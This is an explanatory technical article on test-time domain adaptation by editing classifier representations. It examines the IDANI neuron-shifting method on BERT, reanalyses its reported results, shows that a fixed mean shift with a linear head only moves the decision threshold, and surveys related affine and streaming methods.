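# Counterfactual Representations for Classifiers under Distribution Shift

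## What problem is a counterfactual representation meant to solve?

A sentiment classifier labels text as positive or negative. If it is trained only on airline reviews, it may learn that words like "kidnapped" and "terrorist" signal unhappy customers. That rule works for airline reviews, but in a film review the same words may only describe the plot. *IDANI* (Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov, 2022) tested this case with BERT, a language model. After training on airline reviews, BERT classified 75.5% of DVD reviews correctly, compared with 89.2% after training on DVD reviews. Training on book reviews gave 87.9%, which suggests that DVD reviews are not unusually hard and that most of the roughly fourteen-point gap comes from the difference between airline and film reviews.

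A counterfactual representation is one proposed remedy. It leaves the trained classifier unchanged and edits the numbers the classifier computes internally from the film review, so that they resemble those it would have computed if the same opinion had appeared in an airline review.

The *source domain* is the kind of data the classifier was trained on, here airline reviews. The *target domain* is the different kind it receives in use, here unlabelled film reviews. A neural classifier has an *encoder* $g$, which turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers $h = g(x)$, the *representation*, and a *head* $f$, which turns that vector into a predicted class, $\hat{y} = f(h)$. In the airline experiment, BERT is the encoder, $h$ has 768 numbers, and the head is a small classification module. During training, the head received only vectors from airline reviews, so training did not constrain what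 it does with vectors from other regions of the 768-dimensional space. The encoder can map film reviews to those regions.

### Three ways for data to shift

Statisticians describe a domain by a joint probability distribution $p(x,y)$ over inputs and labels. *Distribution shift* means that this distribution differs between source and target. Since

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

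one can sort shifts by which factor changes and which stays put.

- **Covariate shift:** $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, only darker.
- **Label shift:** $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. One object class may dominate a run of images, to take a case from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, although each object looks as it always did.
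- **Concept shift:** $p(y \mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ does not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) locates this where people define classes relative to some frame of reference, as when two employers sort the same pile of applications into strong and weak by different standards.

Concept shift is perhaps the hardest of these to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), because it changes $p(y \mid x)$, which is what a classifier estimates. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, add conditional shift, in which the class proportions stay the same but the inputs within each class change. They also observe that the large majority of methods for adapting a classifier during use address covariate shift.

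Whether the move from airlines to films is also covariate shift depends on what $x$ is. If $x$ is the whole text, it can be, because the text shows that it concerns a film and the right label for that text need not have changed. If $x$ is only the presence of the word "kidnapped", it is not, because the word's relation to the label has changed a good deal. Representations fall somewhere between these cases because an encoder discards information. If the encoder maps a film review praising a kidnapping thriller and an angry airline review to nearly the same vector, an edit applied only to film reviews can still separate them. But if it maps a favourable and an unfavourable film review to the same vector, no later edit can separate them, because the encoder has discarded the information that distinguished them.

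### The question behind the edit

Error bounds give a theoretical reason to move target representations closer to source ones. Results going back to 2006 bound a classifier's error on the target domain by its error on the source domain plus a measure of the shift between the two, so the bound can tighten if the edit shrinks the shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) pursues a bound of the same form while allowing labels to be partly random given the input.

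The edit must also preserve what each review expressed, not just bring the two sets of representations close together. If we replaced the vector of every film review with that of a randomly drawn airline review, the two sets would have the same distribution. The predictions would still be worthless, because a glowing film review could easily receive the vector of a complaint about lost luggage.

This is where the counterfactual comes in. For a film review with representation $h^t$, one asks what its representation would have been if this very review, with its opinion intact, had come from the source domain. Call that $h^s$. Antverg and colleagues say outright that $h^s$ is "impossible to get", since no airline counterpart of the film review exists, and they simulate it. In general one builds some map $T$ from target representations to source-like ones and predicts

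$$\hat{y} = f\big(T(g(x))\big)$$

where the plain classifier would have predicted $f(g(x))$. The map should change whatever in $h^t$ reflects the domain and keep whatever bears on the label. *IDANI* attempts this by shifting only those coordinates of the vector that differ most between the domains. Whether the output deserves the word "counterfactual" in the strict sense of Judea Pearl, who defines the term through a causal model of how the data arose, is a harder question than whether accuracy goes up.

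### Two other things called counterfactual

Machine learning uses the same word for at least two other practices, and a reader who searches for it will mostly find those.

The better known is the *counterfactual explanation*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to account for automated decisions to the people they affect. A bank tells a refused applicant that her income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 she would have got the loan. The explanation names a small change to the facts that would have changed the outcome. *PACE* (2026) states the current formal version, which, with $F$ for the whole classifier, reads

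$$x^{cf} = \arg\min_{x' \in \Omega} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') \neq F(x).$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of inputs that could actually occur and $d$ counts the features that differ. A counterfactual explanation has to flip the prediction, but in domain adaptation the edit should do so only where the classifier is wrong. Of the film reviews above, it should flip the prediction for the quarter that the airline classifier gets wrong and leave the predictions for the other three quarters unchanged. An explanation describes what the classifier does, which need not match reality, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world, as Wachter and colleagues stress. A counterfactual representation is used because someone suspects that the classifier is wrong.

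The other practice adds counterfactual examples to the *training* data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opinion reversed and as little else as possible changed. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into one of the wildest, and three stars into eight. A recurrent network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on rewrites, not much better than a coin toss. Trained on both sets, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. The original network had leaned on cues such as genre, which happen to go with good or bad reviews in the collection. Once each review appears in both a positive and a negative version, genre no longer predicts anything. (BERT was less fragile on this task to begin with.)

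In images, the standard example of such a cue is the green pasture behind most photographs of cows. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) trained separate generators for an object's shape, texture and background, then combined their outputs across classes to produce images such as an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry in a diving scene. Classifiers trained partly on these images performed better on unfamiliar images and were only slightly less accurate on ordinary ones.

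The approach has been less effective than its early results suggested, at least for text. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, attribute this to what they call myopia. A person who rewrites a review changes only some of the words that express its opinion, and a model trained on the original and rewritten reviews learns to ignore the unchanged opinion words along with the irrelevant text. Extra training constraints meant to recover those ignored words improved performance on unfamiliar data by 1.0% to 5.9%.

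In *Robustifying Sentiment Classification by Maximally Exploiting Few Counterfactuals*, De Raedt, Godin and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that falls between the categories. They computed the average difference between the representations of 16 of the hand-written rewrites and those of their originals, separately for positive and negative reviews. They added this difference to the representations of the roughly 1,700 reviews that had no rewrite, gave the resulting vectors the opposite label, and trained a new classifier on everything. With one of their two main encoders, accuracy averaged over three unfamiliar collections was 78.0%, compared with 74.6% for a classifier trained on twice as many ordinary reviews. Adding a random vector of the same length gave 73.1%, so the direction of the offset matters.

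The arithmetic here is close to that of *IDANI*, but the purpose is nearly the reverse. The offset changes the opinion, keeps the domain, and is used for training. So a reader can infer little about an edit's purpose from whether it is made in the text or in the representation.

### What the method has to work with

Counterfactual representations belong to *test-time adaptation*, the setting in which a model already trained on source data adapts while it makes predictions, using only unlabelled test data. Xiao and Snoek distinguish it from three related settings. Classical domain adaptation uses target inputs during training. Domain generalization trains on source data alone and deploys the model without adapting it to target inputs. Source-free adaptation adapts a trained model, but in a separate stage that uses the entire target set before the model makes predictions.

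The user therefore has the frozen model (encoder and head), stored statistics of the source representations, and unlabelled target inputs. The stored statistic is typically the mean, which for BERT is a list of 768 numbers and much easier to keep or share than the training data. One variant of *IDANI* needs only the means, while the other trains a small classifier to tell the domains apart and so needs the source representations themselves. The user has no labels from the target domain, and so cannot directly check whether an edit helped or how strong it should be.

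Whether target inputs arrive one at a time or in batches matters, because a single film review gives almost no information about how film reviews differ from airline reviews on average. Antverg and colleagues computed the target mean from their whole test set, which had 2,000 reviews in the sentiment task. *NEO* (2025), a recent related method, keeps a running mean, which it updates with each new batch and subtracts from every representation before the head. This adds almost no computation, but it assumes that all the test inputs come from one distribution.

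Real streams can violate that assumption. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs and tested it on a benchmark that also contains art, cartoons and sketches. Their intervention recomputed the network's normalization statistics from each batch and averaged predictions over mirrored copies of the images. It worked well when the styles came mixed or in blocks, but when the images came sorted by class, accuracy fell to 22.58%, against 50.88% for the unmodified classifier. They changed normalization inside the network, not the final representation, but any method that estimates the domain from a batch average faces the same difficulty, because the average of a batch that is mostly dogs reflects dogs as much as drawing style. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, judge that methods that instead match test data to stored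 source statistics are effective while those statistics remain representative, but can be brittle under large shifts.

### Why edit the vector and not the review

Changing the review itself would be more natural, and Antverg and colleagues say they would have liked to, but it is hard. The crowd workers in the film-review study only had to reverse an opinion, yet each rewrite took about five minutes and the whole study cost $10,778. Turning a film review into an airline review would mean replacing nearly all of its content while preserving how pleased the writer was, and some content, such as a kidnapping subplot, has no clear airline equivalent. Large language models can now do some of this work; Fan and colleagues mention a system that uses one to write label-reversing edits from a few examples. But rewriting at test time means running a second and probably much larger model on every input,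 and relying on it to preserve the opinion. Editing images is no easier. The generators that Sauer and Geiger built needed a large pretrained image model and a separate network to find the object, and they compose new pictures from random noise and class labels rather than altering a particular photograph that a user has submitted.

A representation is a vector of numbers, so one can average several representations, or subtract one from another and add the difference to a third. The encoder has already done most of the computation before the edit. The edited vector need not correspond to fluent text or a realistic image, because the head's prediction depends only on the vector.

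The drawback is that nobody can read an edited vector. De Raedt and colleagues considered training a decoder to turn their edited vectors back into reviews but judged it infeasible, because the reviews average more than 160 words and a garbled reconstruction could reflect either a bad edit or a bad decoder. A person therefore can't check that the opinion survived in the 768 shifted numbers, as they could with a rewritten review. This is a real concern, since Antverg and colleagues suspect that changing too many of the numbers damages other information the classifier needs.

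## How is one built by shifting a few neurons, and does it work?

If changing too many of the 768 numbers does damage, it matters which ones change. Antverg and colleagues call each number in the representation a *neuron* and rank the neurons by how much they reveal about whether a text comes from the source or the target. They move only the highest-ranked neurons toward the source average.

### The procedure

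1. Pass the source texts and the unlabelled target texts through the encoder, and average each set of representations. This gives a source mean $\bar{v}^s$ and a target mean $\bar{v}^t$.
2. Rank the neurons by domain information. Call the top-ranked neuron $n_1$, the next $n_2$, and so on down to $n_{768}$.
3. In each target representation $h^t$, change the $k$ top-ranked neurons, for $i = 1, \dots, k$, to
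$$\tilde{h}^s_{n_i} = h^t_{n_i} + \alpha_{n_i}\,(\bar{v}^s_{n_i} - \bar{v}^t_{n_i}).$$
4. Give the edited vector $\tilde{h}^s$ to the head, without retraining it, and take its prediction.

The user chooses how many neurons to shift, $k$, and a number $\beta$ that controls how far they shift. The multiplier $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for the top-ranked neuron and falls on a logarithmic scale to 0 for the last of the 768. The defaults are $k = 50$ and $\beta = 8$. Because the scale covers all 768 ranks whatever the value of $k$, the fiftieth neuron still moves a long way. If the multiplier falls in proportion to the logarithm of the rank, as the description most plainly suggests, it is 8 for the first neuron, about 5.2 for the tenth and about 3.3 for the fiftieth.

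Antverg and colleagues tried two rankings. PROBELESS, which comes from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), sorts the neurons by the absolute difference between the two means,

$$r_i = |\bar{v}^s_i - \bar{v}^t_i|.$$

LINEAR trains a linear classifier to tell the domains apart, with a penalty that keeps its weights small, and ranks the neurons by the size of their weights. Dalvi and colleagues introduced it in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), where they found that a network spreads linguistic information over many neurons, with more of it in the top-ranked ones. This uneven spread makes it plausible to edit only 50 of 768 neurons.

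Both rankings ignore the head, so they can favor a neuron that differs greatly between airline and film reviews even if moving it has no effect on the predicted sentiment. PROBELESS also ignores how much a neuron varies within each domain, so a neuron with large, noisy values can outrank one that separates the domains cleanly. The procedure also assumes that a given neuron carries similar information in both domains. Antverg and colleagues acknowledge that this is not necessarily true, but cite their results as support for the assumption.

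### A small example

Suppose the representation has three neurons instead of 768. The source mean is $(2.0, 0.5, 1.0)$ and the target mean is $(0.0, 0.4, 1.2)$. A favourable film review has the representation $(-0.5, 0.9, 1.0)$. The head has weights $(1, 1, -1)$ and predicts "positive" when the weighted sum is above zero. Here the sum is

$$-0.5 + 0.9 - 1.0 = -0.6,$$

so the classifier wrongly calls the review negative.

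The differences between the means are $2.0$, $0.1$ and $-0.2$, so PROBELESS ranks neuron 1 first, then neuron 3, then neuron 2. With $k = 1$, only neuron 1 changes. A multiplier of 1 raises it from $-0.5$ to $1.5$, the score becomes $1.4$, and the prediction becomes correct. The edited value of $1.5$ is also close to the source mean of $2.0$, as expected for a vector that represents an airline review.

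With the default multiplier of 8, neuron 1 moves by 16 instead of 2, to $15.5$. The score is $15.4$ and the prediction is still correct, but it is hard to see how a value of $15.5$ resembles source data with a mean of $2.0$.

This is a general consequence of the formula. Before the edit, the average target value of a neuron lies at some distance from the source mean. Afterwards,

$$\underbrace{\bar{v}^t + \alpha(\bar{v}^s - \bar{v}^t)}_{\text{edited target mean}} - \;\bar{v}^s = (\alpha - 1)(\bar{v}^s - \bar{v}^t).$$

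A multiplier of 1 makes the two means coincide, and any multiplier between 0 and 2 brings them closer together. Above 2, the edited target mean overshoots the source mean and ends up further from it than the unedited mean was. At 8, it is seven times as far away. Antverg and colleagues expect the edit to improve accuracy by making the target representations more similar to the source representations. Measured by means, the default setting makes them less similar for the top-ranked neuron and, on the logarithmic scale described above, for all 50 edited neurons.

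This could be less of a problem if the neurons' values vary widely. If neuron 1 ranges from $-20$ to $20$ across airline reviews, then $15.5$ is not unusual, and eight times a small difference between means may still be small. Antverg and colleagues report neither the spread of the neurons' values nor the distance from the edited vectors to real source vectors, so we can't tell whether the edits produce unusual values. PROBELESS makes the problem worse because it picks the neurons with the largest differences between means. Even if each of the 50 values were ordinary on its own, the encoder might never produce a vector in which those 50 neurons have all shifted together and the other 718 have not.

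### Where the default of 8 comes from

The multiplier makes more sense in the study Antverg and Belinkov chose it for. They wanted to know which neurons in a multilingual version of BERT encode grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. The usual tool for this is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the representation. Researchers rank the neurons by their importance to the probe, then judge the ranking by how accurate the same probe is when given only the top neurons.

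Antverg and Belinkov found two faults in this approach. First, the test doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. In some of their 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe with a deliberately reversed ranking beat another probe with its own preferred ranking. Second, a probe can show that a vector contains information without showing that the model uses it.

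So they altered neurons and looked at the model's output. If the model is given "makes" and the neurons that rank highest for tense are changed, "made" counts as a success because only the tense is different. "Prepared" does not, because it is a different verb. Setting neurons to zero had little effect, and in most cases they could zero about 400 neurons in the second layer without changing the output. Shifting neurons by a multiple of the difference between two means, with the formula that later became step 3 above, worked much better. For Spanish gender in the second layer, zeroing the top 50 PROBELESS neurons produced a word other than the original 1% of the time, and never the intended word. Shifting the same 50 neurons produced a word other than the original 49% of the time, and in 37% of all cases it was the original word with the opposite gender.

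They tried values of $\beta$ from 1 to 12 on held-out data and chose 8 as a compromise, because larger values produced more of the intended changes but also more unintended ones. Overshooting was fairly harmless there, since the aim was to force a present-tense verb into the past and the result didn't need to look like a typical past-tense vector. In domain adaptation, however, the stated reason for expecting the edit to work is that the result resembles the source data. Antverg and colleagues took 8 as their default from the grammar study, without tuning it for domains.

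The grammar study also suggests that shifting neurons can have side effects. PROBELESS was better than the other rankings at finding neurons the model uses for a property, but it also tended to pick neurons the model uses for other properties. In the Spanish example, the gap between 49% and 37% consists of words that changed in some way other than gender. Similarly, the neurons that best separate film reviews from airline reviews may also encode some of the opinion.

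### The experiments

Antverg and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models:

- **Sentiment analysis** on reviews of airlines, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Five domains give 20 ordered pairs of source and target.
- **Natural language inference**, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The five domains, among them fiction, government documents and telephone conversations, give another 20 pairs.
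- **Aspect prediction**, which means marking the words in a review that name a feature under discussion, such as "price" and "service" in a complaint about a shop. The four domains are devices, laptops, restaurants and web services, which gives 12 pairs.

For each of the 52 pairs, they trained a classifier on the source domain five times with different random seeds, using about 1,300 to 3,500 examples. They then classified the target test set with and without the edit. They measured sentiment by accuracy and the other two tasks by F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. They counted a pair as improved if the average gain over the five seeds exceeded its standard error, damaged if the average loss did, and neither otherwise.

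With PROBELESS and the default settings, 21 pairs improved, 9 got worse and 22 did neither. The average gain was 0.25 points. With LINEAR, 23 improved, 7 got worse and 22 did neither, and the average gain was the same.

One standard error is a lenient threshold. If the edit had no effect and the seeds differed only by random noise, a five-seed average would exceed its standard error in the positive direction about 19% of the time, and in the negative direction equally often. About ten of the 52 pairs would then count as improvements by chance, and about ten as declines. The 21 improvements are more than chance would give, but many of the gains are tiny. Of the 16 sentiment pairs that start from something other than airline reviews, eight gained only 0.1 or 0.2 points and three showed no change.

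The damage is harder to judge from the tally, because the worst sentiment results are counted as "neither". With PROBELESS, all four pairs that start from airline reviews lost accuracy on average, by between 1.2 and 4.4 points, but the results varied too much for any of them to count as a loss. Airline to books lost 4.4 points with a standard error of 4.8, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 11 points over five seeds. Five classifiers that differed only in their random seeds evidently responded very differently to the same method.

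The table shows the most informative pairs. "Oracle" is the gain with the best $k$ and $\beta$ for each pair, chosen using the test labels.

| Source → target | Unedited | Default, PROBELESS | Default, LINEAR | Oracle, PROBELESS | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants → Service (F1) | 33.2 | +11.2 | +2.4 | +18.8 | 81.2 |
| Restaurants → Laptops (F1) | 44.1 | +9.5 | +2.2 | +14.4 | 85.5 |
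| Service → Restaurants (F1) | 55.6 | −4.2 | −0.7 | +0.3 | 83.4 |
| Device → Restaurants (F1) | 36.9 | −3.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 | 83.4 |
| Slate → Telephone (F1) | 63.7 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.0 | 68.3 |
| Airline → Books (accuracy) | 77.4 | −4.4 | +2.0 | +3.0 | 88.0 |
| Airline → DVD (accuracy) | 75.5 | −2.2 | +2.1 | +4.9 | 89.2 |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text attaches the gains of 18.8 and 14.4 to the wrong target domains. Slate is an online magazine.)

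The method works best from Restaurants to Service, where the default edit adds 11.2 points without any labels. That is a large improvement for so little computation, but it raises the score to only 44.4, while a model trained on service reviews reaches 81.2. In the opposite direction, the same edit lowers the score by 4.2 points with a standard error of 0.7, so the loss is not noise. On aspect prediction, the default edit improves results for seven of the twelve pairs and worsens them for the other five, including all three that start from device reviews. Each change is larger than its standard error.

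The whole of the PROBELESS average also comes from two pairs, Restaurants to Service and Restaurants to Laptops. Without them, the appendix figures for the remaining 50 pairs average about −0.2 points. With default settings, PROBELESS averages −0.2 for sentiment, 0.0 for inference and +1.3 for aspect prediction, while LINEAR averages +0.4, +0.2 and +0.3. Without the same two pairs, LINEAR still averages about +0.2 overall. Someone using the method with default settings and no labels would probably do better with LINEAR, although Antverg and colleagues favour PROBELESS.

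### What the oracle figures mean

They favour PROBELESS because of the oracle results, which use the best settings for each pair. PROBELESS improved 51 of the 52 pairs, made none worse, and gained 1.77 points on average. LINEAR improved 50 pairs and gained 0.93 points on average. PROBELESS did better than LINEAR in 47 pairs.

The search can't select a setting that performs worse than the unedited classifier, because it covers values of $k$ from 0 to 768 and $k = 0$ leaves the representation unchanged. If every edit does harm, the search returns the unedited classifier, with a gain of zero.

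The search also produces apparent gains by chance. Among many combinations of $k$ and $\beta$, some will get a few more test examples right by accident, and the oracle picks those. For books to electronics, the oracle gain is 0.1 points, or two reviews out of 2,000. A gain this small still counts as an improvement if it is consistent across seeds, which is easy to achieve when no seed can show a loss. The gains of 14 and 19 points, and the 4.9 for airline to DVD, are far too large to be explained by chance, but the "51 of 52" figure is weak evidence of how often the method works.

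The search shows that no single setting suits every pair. With $k = 50$, the best $\beta$ for airline to DVD is 5, while Restaurants to Service would benefit from a value above 8. With $\beta = 8$, airline to DVD does best with few neurons, while Restaurants to Service keeps improving until about 100. Antverg and colleagues say that the settings should depend on the task and the domains, but that it is unclear how to choose them. They suggest labelling some target data and using it to search for settings.

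The experiments don't compare the method with any other. Classical domain adaptation can't be used in this setting, and the inference-time methods available then needed several source domains, so it is fair to leave them out. But the setting does allow a much simpler baseline, which the algebra of the edit suggests.

### With a linear head, the edit moves a threshold

The argument in this part is a derivation from the formula in step 3. It is not a result that Antverg and colleagues report.

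The means, the ranking, $k$ and $\beta$ are the same for every target input. The edit therefore adds one fixed vector to every target representation. Call it $\delta$, with zeros for the neurons that don't move. Suppose the task has two classes and the head is linear, with weights $w$ and bias $b$, so that it predicts "positive" when $w \cdot h + b > 0$. Then the score of an edited representation is

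$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b \;=\; w \cdot h + \big(b + w \cdot \delta\big).$$

Here $w \cdot \delta$ is the same number for every input, so editing all the representations gives exactly the same predictions as adding $w \cdot \delta$ to the bias instead, which moves the threshold between the classes.

In the three-neuron example, the edit adds the same amount, $w \cdot \delta$, to every film review's score, including that of the favourable review it corrected. This amount is 2 when the multiplier is 1, so the edited classifier classifies every review that originally scored above $-2$ as positive. With a multiplier of 8, the threshold falls to $-16$. A review exactly at the target mean originally scores $0.0 + 0.4 - 1.2 = -0.8$, so the default edit classifies practically all film reviews as positive unless they are spread very widely around their mean.

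This puts firm limits on what the edit can do:

- It cannot change the order of the inputs. If the airline classifier scores a glowing film review at $-3$ and a scathing one at $-1$, no choice of neurons, $k$ or $\beta$ will put the glowing one on top.
- All the predictions that change do so in the same direction. If $w \cdot \delta$ is positive, some reviews go from negative to positive and none go the other way. The edit can correct favourable reviews that the classifier took for complaints, or complaints that it took for praise, but never both at once.
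- The ranking, $k$ and $\beta$ matter only through the one number $w \cdot \delta$. Two edits that move entirely different neurons make identical predictions if they happen to give the same value.

With three or more classes, the edit adds a fixed amount to each class's score. This amount can differ between classes, so the edit can favour some classes over others, but it doesn't change how inputs rank by the difference between any two classes' scores.

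Moving a badly placed threshold can still help a great deal. Shifting all the neurons with a multiplier of exactly 1 makes the average score of the target inputs equal to that of the source inputs. This correction is sensible when the two domains contain the classes in similar proportions and the encoder has given every film review a lower score, but it goes wrong when the proportions differ. The limits above also apply only to shifts that are the same for every input. A map that rescales the neurons, or moves different inputs by different amounts, can change the order of the scores.

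### Which of the three tasks have a linear head?

Antverg and colleagues edit the output of BERT's last layer and do not describe the heads that follow it. If they used standard heads, the answer depends on the task.

For aspect prediction, the standard BERT tagger passes each word's vector directly to a linear layer. With this design, the equivalence is exact, and every gain and loss in the aspect results comes from making the tagger more or less likely to mark a word.

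For sentiment and inference, the edited vector is the one BERT computes for a marker at the start of the text, and it represents the whole text. BERT's pooling layer passes this vector through a tanh function, which maps any number into the range from $-1$ to $1$, according to the documentation of *bert_pooler*, a component of the language-processing library AllenNLP. In the standard BERT classifier, the linear layer comes after the pooling layer, according to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *What is the classification head doing exactly?* If the edit happens before the pooling layer, the equivalence is only approximate, and the edit can in principle change the order of the inputs.

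With a large multiplier, however, tanh is more likely to erase differences between inputs than to help sort them. If one unit of the pooling layer receives 0.2 for one review and 1.0 for another, tanh turns these into about 0.20 and 0.76. If a strong edit first adds 3 to both inputs, the outputs become 0.997 and 0.999. When this happens in many units, the linear layer receives nearly the same vector for every review and predicts the same class for almost all of them. This might be why the default edit failed so erratically on airline classifiers, though a threshold that had moved too far would produce similar accuracy figures.

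### Reading the results again

Several findings fit the threshold account well, most clearly the comparison of neuron rankings on the airline classifiers. The oracle gains with PROBELESS are 3.0 points for books, 4.9 for DVDs, 2.3 for electronics and 2.3 for kitchen appliances. With LINEAR they are 2.9, 4.2, 2.3 and 2.2, and all the differences are well within the standard errors. If the method works by moving a threshold, any ranking that can reach the right threshold should do about equally well. The choice of ranking would probably matter more if the method worked by finding the neurons that encode the domain.

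The account also explains why airline to DVD works best with fewer neurons (a smaller $k$) and a smaller $\beta$, while Restaurants to Service works best with more neurons and a larger $\beta$. Lowering either $k$ or $\beta$ usually makes the shift smaller.

Where the rankings do differ in their results, the size of the edit may be the reason. PROBELESS gives the largest multipliers to the neurons with the widest gaps, so for a given $k$ and $\beta$ no other ranking moves the vector further. LINEAR often picks neurons with narrower gaps. With default settings, both its gains and its losses on aspect prediction are much smaller than those of PROBELESS (see the table). Comparing the two at equal settings therefore doesn't separate the effect of which neurons move from the effect of how far the vector moves. Even the oracle comparison may not separate them. On Restaurants to Service, LINEAR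 gains at most 6.8 points and PROBELESS 18.8, but the search stops at $\beta = 10$, and LINEAR may not reach the best threshold within that limit.

Antverg and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the edit acts on the domain itself: lists of the words whose own labels, or whose sentences' labels, improved most. For airline to DVD the list includes "terrorist", "kidnapped" and "obsessive". For restaurants to laptops it includes "speed", "SSD" and "Acer", which a tagger trained on restaurant reviews would hardly ever have seen. The lists show that the corrected errors are the ones a change of domain would cause, but not that the edit responds to the domain of a particular review. Lowering the threshold for "positive" would also correct favourable film reviews that fell just short, and those would tend to contain words like "kidnapped". Similarly, a tagger that marked more words overall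 would pick up "SSD".

The missing baseline is therefore a classifier with an adjusted threshold. Antverg and colleagues could have searched for the best threshold on the test labels, as they did for $k$ and $\beta$, and compared it with the best edit. On aspect prediction, with a strictly linear head that makes a yes-or-no decision for each word, the best threshold would necessarily do at least as well as the best edit. On sentiment and inference, the comparison would show whether passing the shifted vector through the pooling layer adds anything. They advise users to label some target data and search for good settings, but a user with those labels could set the threshold directly. For a two-class task, that means choosing one number instead of a ranking, a $k$ and a $\beta$.

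## How else can a representation be moved towards the training data?

The mean shift adds the same vector to every film review, so with a linear head it can only move the decision threshold. A map can do more if it matches other properties of the source distribution besides the mean, such as how widely each neuron varies, or if it moves different inputs by different amounts. Depending on the method, either approach requires the user to store more statistics, collect more target inputs, or train the classifier differently.

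### Updating the mean shift as inputs arrive

Antverg and colleagues averaged their whole test set before editing any reviews. A user who needs predictions as the inputs arrive has to estimate the target mean from the inputs seen so far. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (2024) introduced FOA, which does this for vision transformers, image networks with the same general design as BERT. FOA shifts the activations of the test images (the numbers the network computes at a given layer) from the target domain towards the source, and updates the direction of the shift as more images arrive.

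The usual way to keep such a direction current is a running average. If batch $j$ has the mean $m_j$, the estimate of the target mean after that batch is

$$\bar{v}^t_j = (1-\rho)\,\bar{v}^t_{j-1} + \rho\, m_j,$$

and the edit adds $\bar{v}^s - \bar{v}^t_j$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a batch has a weight of 10% when it arrives and about 3.5% ten batches later. A small $\rho$ gives a steadier estimate, but it reacts slowly. If film reviews give way to reviews of kitchen appliances, the first appliance reviews receive an edit meant for films.

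FOA needs statistics from only 32 source images. That is reasonable for an average, since the standard error of a mean over 32 examples is about 18% of the standard deviation.

Besides the shift, FOA adds a *prompt*, an extra piece of input, and searches for a good one by trying random variations and keeping those that score well on a measure that needs no labels. Neither part uses backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients, so FOA needs much less memory than methods that do. An 8-bit vision transformer with FOA outperformed the 32-bit version with Tent, a method that updates the model by gradient descent during use, and used up to 24 times less memory. This comparison tested the shift and the prompt together, so we can't tell from it how much the shift contributes.

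All the inputs in a batch still receive the same shift. If the shift acts on the final representation and the head is linear, it only moves a threshold, which drifts as the stream changes. *NEO* also uses a running target mean but stores no source mean. These methods assume that only the location of the representations has changed and that recent inputs contain the classes in roughly the usual proportions.

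### Matching the spread as well

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the source data, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 across the target data. For one film review its value is 5. Matching the means subtracts 3 and gives 2. But 5 was one standard deviation above the target mean, while 2 is two standard deviations above the source mean. A fairly ordinary film review has turned into an unusual airline review. Matching the spread too gives

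$$T(h) = \mu_s + \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}(h - \mu_t) = 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(5-3) = 1,$$

which is one standard deviation above the source mean. The displacement now depends on the input: a value of 5 moves by 4, a value of 3 moves by 3, and a value of −3 stays where it is.

With 768 neurons, one could apply this formula to each neuron separately, but that would ignore how the neurons vary together. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived the general version. They wanted to change a property of a text, such as the gender of the person it describes, by moving the vectors of one group onto those of another. If the two groups are the target and source domains, their map is

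$$T(h) = \mu_s + W(h - \mu_t),$$

where $W$ is a 768-by-768 matrix. A map of this kind, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, is called *affine*.

The means match whatever $W$ is. To match the spread, $W$ must also satisfy

$$W \Sigma_t W^\top = \Sigma_s,$$

where $\Sigma_t$ and $\Sigma_s$ are the covariance matrices, which hold the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. This condition does not settle $W$. In the one-neuron example it reads $4w^2 = 1$, so $w$ can be $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The negative solution sends 5 to −1 and reverses the order of all the reviews. A neuron whose value rose with the writer's approval would then fall with it, although its mean and spread would match the source perfectly. In 768 dimensions infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition. (In an appendix, Singh and colleagues write that the two conditions alone determine the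 solution, but $-\tfrac12$ is a counterexample.)

The choice among these matrices therefore rests on a further requirement, that the map should change the representations as little as possible. Singh and colleagues measure the change by the average squared distance between a vector and its edited version. Under the two conditions above, this works out as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - T(h)\|^2 = \|\mu_t - \mu_s\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s - 2\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_t),$$

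where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $W$, and the matrix that makes $\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_t)$ largest is

$$W = \Sigma_t^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_t^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s\,\Sigma_t^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}.$$

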